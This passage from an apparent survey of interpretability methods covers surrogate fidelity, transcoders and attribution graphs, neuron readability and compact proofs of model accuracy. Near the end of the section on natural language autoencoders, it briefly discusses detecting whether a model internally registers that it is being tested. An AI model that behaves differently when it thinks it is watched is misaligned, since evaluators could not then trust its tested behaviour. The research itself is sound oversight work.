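where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. For the real solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1 per cent of the recorded points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated the exercise with force strengths from 10,000 simulated systems. A program then searched for the formula in m₁, m₂ and r that best fitted the network's predictions, a method called symbolic regression.

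The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The program found Newton's law in all five samples when it used a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method could find the law.

A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the network may have had no way to learn the masses from positions. The researchers partly addressed this by including two force values from each test system in the further training, so the network mainly had to account for distance. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the best formula for its predictions, which was proportional to m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

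In a different test, which did not involve force, the team made up 100 small tasks. In each task, the network had to compute a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After further training on a task, the network often gave similar answers for systems in very different physical states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

The strange formulas are better evidence that the network had not adopted Newton's law than that it had adopted five other laws. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, even if the predictions are inaccurate and follow no simple rule. The formulas also describe networks after further training, which changes the weights, so they may not describe anything in the original network.

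The network could predict orbits without computing forces. Johannes Kepler predicted planetary positions from geometric patterns, such as the elliptical shape of orbits, decades before Newton introduced his law of gravitation. Training on positions rewards any method that continues an orbit correctly.

Vafa and colleagues suspect that networks keep only as much information as their training task demands. They tested this with the board game Othello. After training networks on lists of moves, they trained one of them further to reconstruct the board. The boards it produced often contained mistakes, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the true board. This cannot be the whole explanation, because two boards with the same legal moves now may have different legal moves a turn later. A network that always confused them would soon predict illegal moves.

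The orbit study best supports the view that researchers had checked too few consequences. The network's behaviour on a second task was enough to reveal the failure, without anyone looking inside it. The network does predict orbits, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that it has learned Newtonian mechanics, which implies much more than a list of positions.

### The same answers for different reasons

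People who use commercial language models usually cannot see inside them, so outside researchers often study an open model and hope that their findings carry over. The open model then serves as a small model of the closed one, although it is not always smaller. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how well this works at three levels:

- prediction fidelity, or how closely the two models' confidence in the possible answers agrees;
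- attribution fidelity, or how closely they agree on the effect of deleting each piece of the prompt;
- mechanistic fidelity, or how closely their internal responses to the same deletions agree, together with measures of where their attention goes.

The main test used 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much each model's log-odds changed, where log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the model gave to "true" and "false". To compare two models, they squared the correlation between these changes. A value of 1 means one model's changes are an exact linear function of the other's.

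The table gives the median over all pairs of the five models that the team could examine internally.

| What the comparison covers | Median squared correlation |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | 0.65 |
| Effect of deleting a sentence on the log-odds | 0.40 |
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.90 |
| Size of the internal change after a deletion | 0.84 |
| Whether that change points towards "true" or "false" | 0.20 |
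| One model's attention against another's deletion effects | 0.005 |

Across all eleven models in the study, including versions of GPT and Gemini, the medians were 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for attributions. Attribution agreement fell to 0.17 when the team deleted single words instead of sentences. Measurement noise does not explain the 0.45 for sentences, because repeated measurements suggested that agreement could have reached at least 0.91.

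The gap between predictions and attributions partly reflects how Chlenski and colleagues measured agreement. Suppose two models give average log-odds of 5 to true statements and −5 to false ones, in equal numbers, and their scores vary independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 2. The squared correlation between their scores is then (25/29)², or 0.74, even though the models agree only on the answers. When the team looked only at questions whose correct answer was "true", the medians were 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for attributions. For "false", they were 0.41 and 0.43. Among questions that both models answered correctly, attributions agreed more closely than predictions, with medians of 0.56 and 0.21 for "true" and 0.51 and 0.20 for "false". This selection restricts the range of the log-odds, which may lower the figures for predictions, but the results show that predictions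 don't always agree more closely than attributions.

Agreement at one level therefore doesn't reliably predict agreement at the next. The attention figures in particular suggest that similar workings don't guarantee similar consequences. The models attended to the same sentences almost regardless of size, but one model's attention barely helped predict which deletions would change another's answer. Attention may be the wrong part of the workings to compare, because the direction of the internal change matters more for the answer, and the models did differ in that direction.

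A surrogate can still be useful within a narrower scope. One team used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the one-third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for a simple method based on shared words and 29 per cent for chance. On the other questions it was right 47 per cent of the time. Researchers can identify the favourable questions using Qwen alone, so they can state the restriction before they examine GPT-4o.

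This study mainly supports checking the particular consequence a claim is about. For example, an auditor who wants to know which evidence a closed model relies on should compare the effects of deleting that evidence. This requires no access to the model's internals, as long as its outputs include probabilities.

### Choosing what to test

A wider or finer test of consequences exposed the mismatch in every one of these cases, but researchers had to choose which test to run. They would have had little reason to check pairs of numbers on opposite sides of a circle without the idea that a network might average two points. They got that idea from studying the network's embeddings and scores, and it let them work out which intervention would cause problems and for which sums.

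A rough account of the workings can help in this way before anyone has established a full structural match. An account that is partly wrong, as the clock apparently was for ordinary networks, can still lead to an informative experiment. Without one, researchers have to guess which new conditions matter, and they can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts a language model accepts.

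## How faithful are compact descriptions built from a network's activations?

Researchers could come up with the clock and pizza algorithms because adding on a circle is a simple task that people understand. Nobody has a similar list of candidate algorithms for a language model that completes arbitrary text. A common alternative is to train a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the language model. The small model is then built from the second network's units that are active on a given prompt, whether or not those units correspond to anything in the language model.

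### More features than neurons

Researchers turned to trained substitutes largely because of a theory called superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition as a network's representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French. The theory treats a layer's activations as a weighted sum of directions,

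h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …,

where f₁ is the value of the first feature and w₁ is its direction. A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more features than that, some directions overlap, and an attempt to read one feature picks up traces of others.

A single number can store two features with few errors if the features are rare. Suppose the features are "in French" and "about law", each of which is 0 or 1. Let h = f₁ − f₂, and read the features back as max(0, h) and max(0, −h). A French text about cooking gives h = 1, so the readings are 1 and 0. An English text about law gives h = −1, so the readings are 0 and 1. The readings are wrong only for a French text about law, because the two values cancel and both readings are 0. If each feature occurs independently in 1 per cent of texts, this happens once in 10,000 texts.

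Shi and colleagues report that a readout of this kind recovers almost all the variation in two such features as they become rarer. A readout that uses only a weighted sum always misses at least half of the variation in each. The number of features a layer stores therefore depends on which readouts a researcher allows, much as the algorithms a network appears to carry out depend on which alignment maps the researcher allows.

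Superposition would explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated things, but such neurons don't prove that it occurs. In the two-neuron network that represented its inputs rotated by 20 degrees, each neuron responded to both inputs, even though the inputs' directions were at right angles and there were no more features than neurons.

### How a transcoder learns

A transcoder tries to separate the features by imitating a layer with a large number of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, use this version:

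z = top-K(W_E x + b_E), ŷ = W_D z + b_D.

The first formula turns the layer's input x into one number for each unit, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. Each remaining number multiplies its unit's output direction, a column of W_D. The sum of these products, plus a constant, is the transcoder's estimate ŷ of the layer's output. Researchers also call the units features because they hope each one stands for one feature of the input.

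Training adjusts the weights so that ŷ comes close to the layer's real output y. It does this by reducing the average of ‖y − ŷ‖², the squared distance between the two lists. The top-K rule takes care of sparsity, meaning that few units are active at once. Other designs let any number of units be active but charge for them. Training then minimises a total such as

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …),

where λ sets the price of activity and no activation can be negative. Each output direction must also have length 1, or the transcoder could avoid the charge by shrinking its activations and lengthening the directions.

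This loss does not reward readable units. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this point about sparse autoencoders, which use the same technique to reconstruct a layer's activations instead of imitating its computation. People name the units afterwards by looking for what the inputs that activate them have in common. The loss also does not depend on how the layer computes y.

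### From transcoders to a graph

Putting transcoders in place of a network's ordinary layers gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built one in 2025 from a cross-layer transcoder, in which a unit reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of several later ones. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, used the simpler kind, with a separate transcoder for each layer. They go from the replacement model to an account of one prompt as follows:

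1. Run the prompt and freeze the attention patterns, along with the steps that rescale activations.
2. Calculate the direct effect of each active feature on later features and on the output. This is exact for the replacement model, because only multiplication and addition remain once those steps are frozen.
3. Keep the 4,096 most influential features, then prune the graph until what remains carries 80 per cent of the influence.

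The result is a graph of influences running from the prompt's tokens through the features to the possible outputs. This graph is the small model, but the replacement model it comes from is large. Mao and colleagues' transcoders have 163,840 features per layer, even for a network with only 600 million weights.

Such a graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the attention heads attended where they did. It also has no features for the part of a layer's output that the transcoder misses, y − ŷ. Researchers can add this error back as a fixed quantity to make the totals right for one prompt, but then part of the calculation depends on numbers that nobody can interpret. If they leave it out, each layer's error affects the input to the next.

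Since the graph describes a substitute, researchers have to test it on the original network. Šekrst and Geld recount a 2025 example in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, a feature for Texas became active before the answer "Austin". When the team replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

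Šekrst and Geld consider this the best available kind of test. The effect appears in the original network's answer, and a substitute that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear. But the features the team manipulated still came from the transcoder, so the test reduces reliance on the substitute without eliminating it. Each graph also took a great deal of human work to make.

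### Matching outputs without finding the causes

Mao and colleagues studied how language models maintain a memory of earlier conversations. The model extracts facts from a conversation, then decides whether to add each fact to its memory, change or delete an old one, or do nothing. Later it answers questions from the stored facts. For the smallest network, Qwen3-0.6B, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's 98.7 per cent of the time.

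The team then switched off the ten most important features in the graphs for each operation. The figures show how many percentage points more this changed the probability of the network's own answer than switching off random active features in the same layers did.

| Operation | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts | 0.4 | 69.7 |
| Deciding what to do with them | 25.9 | 41.7 |
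| Answering from memory | 1.2 | 37.4 |

In the small network, the effects on extracting and answering were indistinguishable from zero. But the network answered 34 per cent of the questions correctly, and the team traced only cases in which the operation had succeeded, so some part of the network must perform these operations. The attention heads, which the method holds fixed, may perform them, or so many features may contribute that switching off ten has little effect. The second explanation fits a network with 8 billion weights, where switching off 100 features instead of ten increased the effect on extraction from 22 to 36 points. One could not tell from the replacement model's near-perfect output agreement that the selected features had so little effect in the small network.

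Interventions also showed that some features that affected predictions did not store the answer itself. In the 8-billion-weight network, extracting and answering relied on a shared group of features in the late layers. The team copied the activations of ten of these features between unrelated prompts. Copying within the same operation changed 110 of 200 predictions, while copying comparable features from the same layers changed none. But the network never switched to the answer from the prompt that supplied the activations. If the features had stored that answer, in the way the Texas feature seemed to store the state, the network should have switched to it at least sometimes.

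The graphs were still useful. In 76 per cent of cases, the team identified the operation responsible for a wrong answer by measuring which groups of features were active. A language model that read the record of what had happened identified it in 73 per cent.

Chess allows a stricter check on what features represent, because a program can work out whether a square is under attack. Lin and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that plays at grandmaster strength even without searching ahead, and trained sparse substitutes for its attention heads and its other layers. They wrote rules for some of the features and measured how well each rule matched the feature's activity. One feature was active on the opponent's knights and nowhere else in the sample. Another seemed to mark threats of checkmate by the opponent's queen. Its rule held 67 per cent of the time the feature was active,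 but the feature was active in only 10 per cent of the cases where the rule held. Lin and colleagues attribute such low coverage to feature splitting, in which several narrow features each cover part of one concept.

Three chess players rated how consistent the activations looked, giving the transcoder's features 4.15 out of 5 and the network's own neurons 2.05.

The team also examined a position where White could give checkmate in one move. The network gave that move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, and gave a different check 35.8 per cent. The graph suggested that the network gave too much weight to a pawn's defensive role. To test graphs like this, the team subtracted a feature's contribution from the network's activations and measured the change in the probability of each move. This test shows that a direction affects the move, but parasite features can pass it even though the network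 doesn't treat their directions as units.

### The right outputs by a different computation

A substitute can match a layer's outputs on every training example and still compute them differently, a problem known as mechanistic unfaithfulness. The penalty on activity can favor such substitutes, as a small example shows.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, x₁ for "in French" and x₂ for "about law", and two neurons that simply pass them on:

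y₁ = max(0, x₁), y₂ = max(0, x₂).

A faithful transcoder needs two features, one for each property. But a transcoder with three features can produce the same outputs more cheaply:

- "French but not law", max(0, x₁ − x₂), which writes to the first output;
- "law but not French", max(0, x₂ − x₁), which writes to the second;
- "French law", √2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which writes equally to both along a direction of length 1.

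| Input (x₁, x₂) | Output of the layer and both transcoders | Charge for two features | Charge for three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

Both transcoders reproduce the layer perfectly on these inputs. If the four inputs are equally common, the average sparsity penalty is λ for the faithful transcoder and 0.85λ for the one that has memorised a combination, so the second has the lower loss. A top-K transcoder limited to one active feature would have to memorise the combination to get the last row right. A researcher who read off its features would wrongly report that the network has a unit for French legal texts.

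The layer and the three-feature transcoder differ on other inputs. For (0.5, 0.5), the layer gives (0.5, 0.5) and the transcoder gives (0, 0). If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1 while x₂ stays at 1, the layer's first output rises to 1.1 and its second stays at 1. Both of the transcoder's outputs change, giving (1.2, 1.1), so it misrepresents which outputs each input affects, even very close to an example it reproduces perfectly.

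Training on inputs of many different strengths would penalise these errors, so the example doesn't show how common the problem is. More features leave more room for it, though. Ten independent yes-or-no properties need ten features, but they can occur in 1,023 combinations with at least one present. Giving a combination its own feature saves the most when that combination is common.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

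In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested whether transcoders improve on the network's own neurons. In each layer, they kept only the most strongly activated neurons for each token, typically about 50, and set the others to zero. They compared the resulting networks with replacement models on two measures. The first is a form of output agreement, the distance between the network's original output probabilities and the new ones. The second is reconstruction error, the share of the variation in a layer's output that the substitute fails to reproduce.

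Pruning alone did badly on both output agreement and reconstruction. Its reconstruction error was above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average output. The team then trained a single table of weights, used for every input, to correct the pruned layer's output. With it, the pruned neurons beat the transcoders on output agreement but still had much higher reconstruction error. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without affecting what the network does. The comparison favours the neurons somewhat, because the team trained the correction partly on output agreement, whereas the usual transcoder loss covers only reconstruction.

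Some transcoder features are nearly copies of single neurons, with almost the same input and output directions. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, these made up 6 to 37 per cent of the transcoder's features, depending on model size, but accounted for 58 to 83 per cent of all feature activity because they were active so often. They were rare in early layers.

The features that copied neurons were more likely than the others to correspond to something in the network. The team compared how small changes in a layer's input affected the outputs of the layer and the transcoder, the same comparison that revealed the memorised combination at (1.1, 1). The effects matched well for the copies and less well for the other features. In late layers, pruned neurons without any correction did at least as well on this test as the whole transcoder.

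The copies of neurons were also more likely to reappear when the team retrained the transcoder from different random weights. With 32,000 features, about 94 per cent of the copies had a close match in the second run, compared with about 9 per cent of the other features. With a million features, slightly more than half of those that recurred were not copies, so Shabalin and Piotrowski overstate the result for very large transcoders when they say that only the copies recur.

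Other features may still be informative. The team took 1,500 two-word phrases and chose the best-matching transcoder feature and the best-matching neuron for each. The text that most strongly activated each one contained the phrase for 76 per cent of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. Someone searching a model for a narrow topic might well want such features. But the sparsity penalty encourages a transcoder to give a common word pair its own unit, whether or not the network has one.

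### Are the neurons readable as they are?

If the parts of a transcoder that best match the network are copies of its neurons, researchers could study the neurons directly. Cammarata argues in his October 2026 essay that they can do this for most neurons. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In it, an image network seemed to spread a car feature over a set of unrelated dog neurons. Later neurons were supposed to recover the feature from that combination, but he now reports that none of them uses the combination.

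He also blames the design of that early network, InceptionV1. When he trained versions with the same size and training data but ordinary later improvements to the architecture, the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to at least 99 per cent. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things.

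Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately in the language model Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He says many apparent mixtures arise as a neuron grows during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains why the neuron responds to all three, but whether they count as one job depends partly on how a job is defined. Cammarata says the percentages depend on such choices and on how weak an activation can be and still count, and he calls his view a working hypothesis.

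*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises reactions to the essay that *MIT Technology Review* collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks it makes the field look further along than it is. He estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of what goes on inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

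Cammarata's and Hilton's figures are compatible because they measure different things. Someone could know the main function of almost every neuron and still not know how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

The month after the essay, Cammarata and several colleagues published more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in those experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents describe what each neuron responds to, and another model used these descriptions to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. That figure comes from comparisons with random text, which should be easy to distinguish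 from passages that activate, for example, a neuron that responds to mentions of Colorado.

A harder test used a neuron's description as a small model of that neuron. The team deleted the neuron, had a language model predict its strong activations from the description alone, and put the predictions back into the network. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that this kind of repair could undo. The result is good evidence of interventional agreement for one neuron at a time, at least when the neuron is strongly active.

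How easy the whole network is to describe depends on how many neurons each prediction needs. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the pruning test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 38 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rises with size in the three other families of ordinary, single-group models. Tigges and colleagues did not prune the one expert that is always active in the model they studied. Including its neurons raises the share that their rule keeps from 7.8 per cent to about 18 per cent.

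Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that earlier researchers judged neurons too much by what activates them and too little by what they contribute to the output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated concepts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel's author, but in each case it makes the word "John" more likely. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. These results support both the claim that single neurons are readable and the objection that understanding an answer requires understanding many of them together.

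### Putting activations into words

Another approach is to have a language model describe a whole layer's activations in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method for this, the natural language autoencoder, in 2026. As Šekrst and Geld explain, it consists of two altered copies of the target network, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives an activation vector h in place of a word and writes four or five short fragments of text about it. The reconstructor produces a vector ĥ from that text alone, and training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h.

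The usual score is the share of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The versions for three Claude models score between about 0.6 and 0.8. Each covers a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

Šekrst and Geld argue that this score shows only that the text identifies the activation, not that the description is correct. Suppose an activation is a single number, 3 for prompts that look like tests and −3 for ordinary requests, in equal numbers. The verbaliser writes "the model believes it is being tested" for the first kind and "the model believes the user is real" for the second. If the reconstructor turns these sentences into 1.5 and −1.5, the score is 1 − 2.25/9, or 0.75. The score would be the same if the verbaliser wrote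 "apple" and "pear" instead and the reconstructor learned to turn those words into 1.5 and −1.5.

In practice the method is unlikely to produce "apple" and "pear". Before the main training, both copies learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text preceding each activation, and a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from that style. These measures keep the text readable, but they don't test whether it is true. The verbaliser is also a complete language model, so it can use an activation to draw conclusions that the target network never drew. The flexible alignment maps that learned to do the task with the names had the same problem.

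Tests that don't use the score give stronger support. When Claude was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description indicated that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, turned both versions into activations and used the difference to steer the network. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time. In another case, the descriptions suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt indicated this. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers.

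These cases show that a description can contain information that affects the output or points to a real fault. Šekrst and Geld accept that such states have effects, but question the words used to describe them. Steering would work equally well whether the state was a belief, a record of the instructions or just a tendency to produce a certain output. Anthropic says it reads the descriptions for general themes rather than single claims, and checks findings with other methods before fully trusting them.

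The choice of words matters most when a description says that the model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared test transcripts with real ones, steered the network towards and away from this state, and made the prompts more realistic. Each time, the measure changed as they expected. But a state that recorded only how artificial a prompt looked would have changed in the same way. To distinguish that state from a belief about being tested, researchers would need prompts for which the two would differ, such as an artificial-looking request that the model has good reason to think is real.

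## How much of a network's accuracy can a short description account for?

A readable description of a network can be wrong in ways its authors don't notice. Some researchers therefore judge an explanation by what it lets them work out. Someone who knows why a network gets its answers right should be able to establish how often it does so with less computation than running it on every input. This standard doesn't depend on how many parts of the explanation match the network, or on a sample of outputs. An explanation is better if deriving the network's accuracy from it takes less computation or gives a result closer to the true value.

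In the pairs task, knowing how a network is structured can reduce the number of checks needed to verify it. With 64 kinds of object, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. If a network works like M, its record of the first pair depends only on those two objects, so 4,096 checks can show that this record is always right. Another 4,096 checks cover the second pair, and four more cover the ways of combining the two records, making 8,196 in all. Learning that a network works like M\*, which uses all four objects in a single step, saves no checks unless someone also finds a pattern inside that step.

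### Proving that a network finds the largest number

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 151 small transformers. Each read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The transformers had one attention head and no feed-forward layers, and their accuracy averaged 99.92 per cent.

The head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, it gives a number about 3.44 times as much weight as the next lower integer, so even in the list 31, 30, 30, 30, it gives 31 a share of 1/(1 + 3/3.44), or 53 per cent, of the weight.

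To turn this account into a proof, the team devised calculations on a network's weights and proved that, for any network of this design, the result of each calculation never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Running one on a particular network therefore gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The record of the run is the longest part of the proof, so the number of arithmetic operations in the run measures the proof's length.

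| What the proof uses | Operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it checks every input | 140 trillion | 99.9 |
| The division of the network into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3 |
| The rule that attention grows with the number | 2 million | 70.2 |
| The same rule, with cruder handling of sums | 2 million | 34.9 |

The second proof is shorter because the head's weights always add up to 1, so the network's behaviour on a mixed list follows from its behaviour on simpler ones. For example, the network must be right on 5, 9, 40, 12 if it is right on every list that keeps the 40 and the final 12 and uses at most one other number from the original, such as 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12. The third proof also groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for them.

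The last two rows differ in how they treat quantities that vary together. Suppose one part of a score is y and another is −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but taking the worst case of each part separately gives 0 and −10, so the total appears to go as low as −10. Moving the predictable −y into the first part before taking the worst case avoids this mistake. The team could tell where to do this because they knew which parts of the network vary together.

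Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, shorter proofs generally gave looser guarantees. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention followed the simple rule more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for any causal account of a network, however researchers arrived at it, because it tests accuracy and simplicity together.

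### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues had difficulty with the parts of the network that fit no pattern. Attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights, and both the individual tables and their product were very close to simple patterns. To save computation, the team approximated each table separately, but they then had to assume that the parts that didn't fit the patterns combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was useless.

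If 10,000 errors of size 0.001 have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.1. But someone who cannot rule out that they all have the same sign must allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, a small model could correctly describe everything that matters in a network and still give no guarantee of the network's accuracy.

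The difficulty grows with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to build a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the transcoder that uses one set of features to reproduce the activations of many layers. The limit on the error after each layer is

new limit = K × old limit + error added by this layer,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit reaches 10.2 after ten layers. For a language model with 33 million weights, the researchers could get useful guarantees for single layers but not for the whole network.

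They also used part of the error formula as a penalty in training, to discourage features from interacting at the same neuron. With this penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the model's middle layer preserved 63 per cent of what the full crosscoder achieved, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. Changing how researchers build the substitute may therefore make proofs easier, but it hasn't yet produced a proof for a complete language model.

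### Using proofs to compare explanations

Proofs can also distinguish between rival accounts of the same network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine rearrangements. Five objects can be put in 120 orders, and the network receives two rearrangements and has to name the result of doing one after the other. An earlier explanation held that each neuron responds identically to certain groups of rearrangements. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues added an account of how the neurons fit together, then tested both explanations in four steps:

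1. Use the explanation to construct an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate how far the idealised network's score for the right answer is sure to be ahead of its score for any wrong one.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores can differ from the idealised network's.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is bigger than the difference. The real network must be right on all of these.

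In the new explanation, the idealised network treats every pair of rearrangements alike, so a single run gives the lead for all 14,400 pairs. The calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running the real network on every pair. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks. It guaranteed nothing for about half, and inspection showed that many of those departed from the explanation. The earlier explanation gave no guarantee for any network.

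A false explanation cannot raise the guarantee, because step 3 lowers the guarantee for every difference between the explanation and the real network. This is an advantage over alignment maps like the one in Sutter and colleagues' proof. Checking every answer written into such a map would take at least as long as running the network on every input, so a proof based on it would save no time.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also repeated interventions that earlier researchers had used to support the old explanation, but on a network that it could not fit. The results still supported the explanation. However, the team doesn't treat a failed proof as strong evidence against an explanation. The old explanation was partly right, and the team may have been needlessly pessimistic when turning it into a calculation.

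Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the standard to the networks that add numbers on a circle by the pizza method. Earlier work had described what goes into and comes out of the layer of ordinary neurons, but had established what the layer does only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like one thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. For two inputs a and b, a possible answer c and a circle with frequency k, the area is

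∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running once round the circle. The result is largest when c is the correct sum.

This let them prove an upper limit on the layer's error from its weights alone, without trying every pair of inputs. For the network they studied most closely, they proved that the main non-linear part of the layer differs from the ideal area by at most 48 to 70 per cent of its average size, depending on the circle. The actual difference is 3 to 5 per cent. They attribute the discrepancy to not understanding how rectangles that are too crowded in one place make up for gaps in another.

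### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, takes this approach. Hilton (2026) writes in *AlgZoo* that the centre regards an explanation of a trained network as an estimate of the network's error derived from its structure. A scaling law also predicts error, but from measurements of other networks rather than from this network's weights.

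The usual way to estimate a network's accuracy is to run it on random inputs and count the mistakes. If the network is right 95.3 per cent of the time, an estimate from 1,000 inputs is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points, and one from 100,000 inputs by about 0.07. An estimate derived from the weights does well if its error is smaller than sampling's for the same amount of computation. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes beating random sampling as the main goal of the centre's research. The centre conjectures that a derivation from the weights can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable information about the network's structure.

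### A network with ten weights

The smallest network that the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* works through has two neurons and ten weights. It reads two numbers in turn and has to give the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. It makes a mistake on about one input in 13,000.

A perfect version, which the centre's researchers built by hand, shows the method. After reading the first number, x₀, its neurons hold

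p = max(0, x₀), q = max(0, −x₀).

Whatever the sign of x₀, p − q equals x₀. After the second number, x₁, they hold

p′ = max(0, x₁ − p + q) = max(0, x₁ − x₀), q′ = max(0, p − q − x₁) = max(0, x₀ − x₁).

The score for the first position is p′ − q′, or x₁ − x₀, and the score for the second is the negative of that. For the numbers 1 and 0.5, the scores are −0.5 and 0.5, so the network correctly picks the second position.

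The trained network's weights have the same signs but somewhat different sizes. The researchers proved that the difference between the network's two scores is always a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions the input lies in. In four regions, checking whether a₀ or a₁ is larger is enough to show that the network is always right. The other two regions contain the line x₀ = x₁, so any mismatch between a₀ and a₁ there causes mistakes. In those two regions, a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2,048.

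The error rate can be calculated from geometry. A mismatch of that size tilts the boundary between the network's two answers by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of these regions. The mistakes lie in the two slivers between this boundary and the true line, which together span about 1/2,048 of a radian, or one part in 12,900 of a full circle. The test inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so this is also the expected error rate, and it is very close to the measured one. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have required tens of thousands of inputs.

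### What counts as full understanding

An accurate estimate can still depend on unexplained coincidences. Hilton therefore uses a second measure, surprise accounting, which adds up how surprising each fact in the explanation is and how surprising the accuracy remains afterwards. The unit is the bit, the surprise of correctly calling one coin toss. For the ten-weight network, the bill is roughly as follows:

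- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and four comparisons of size;
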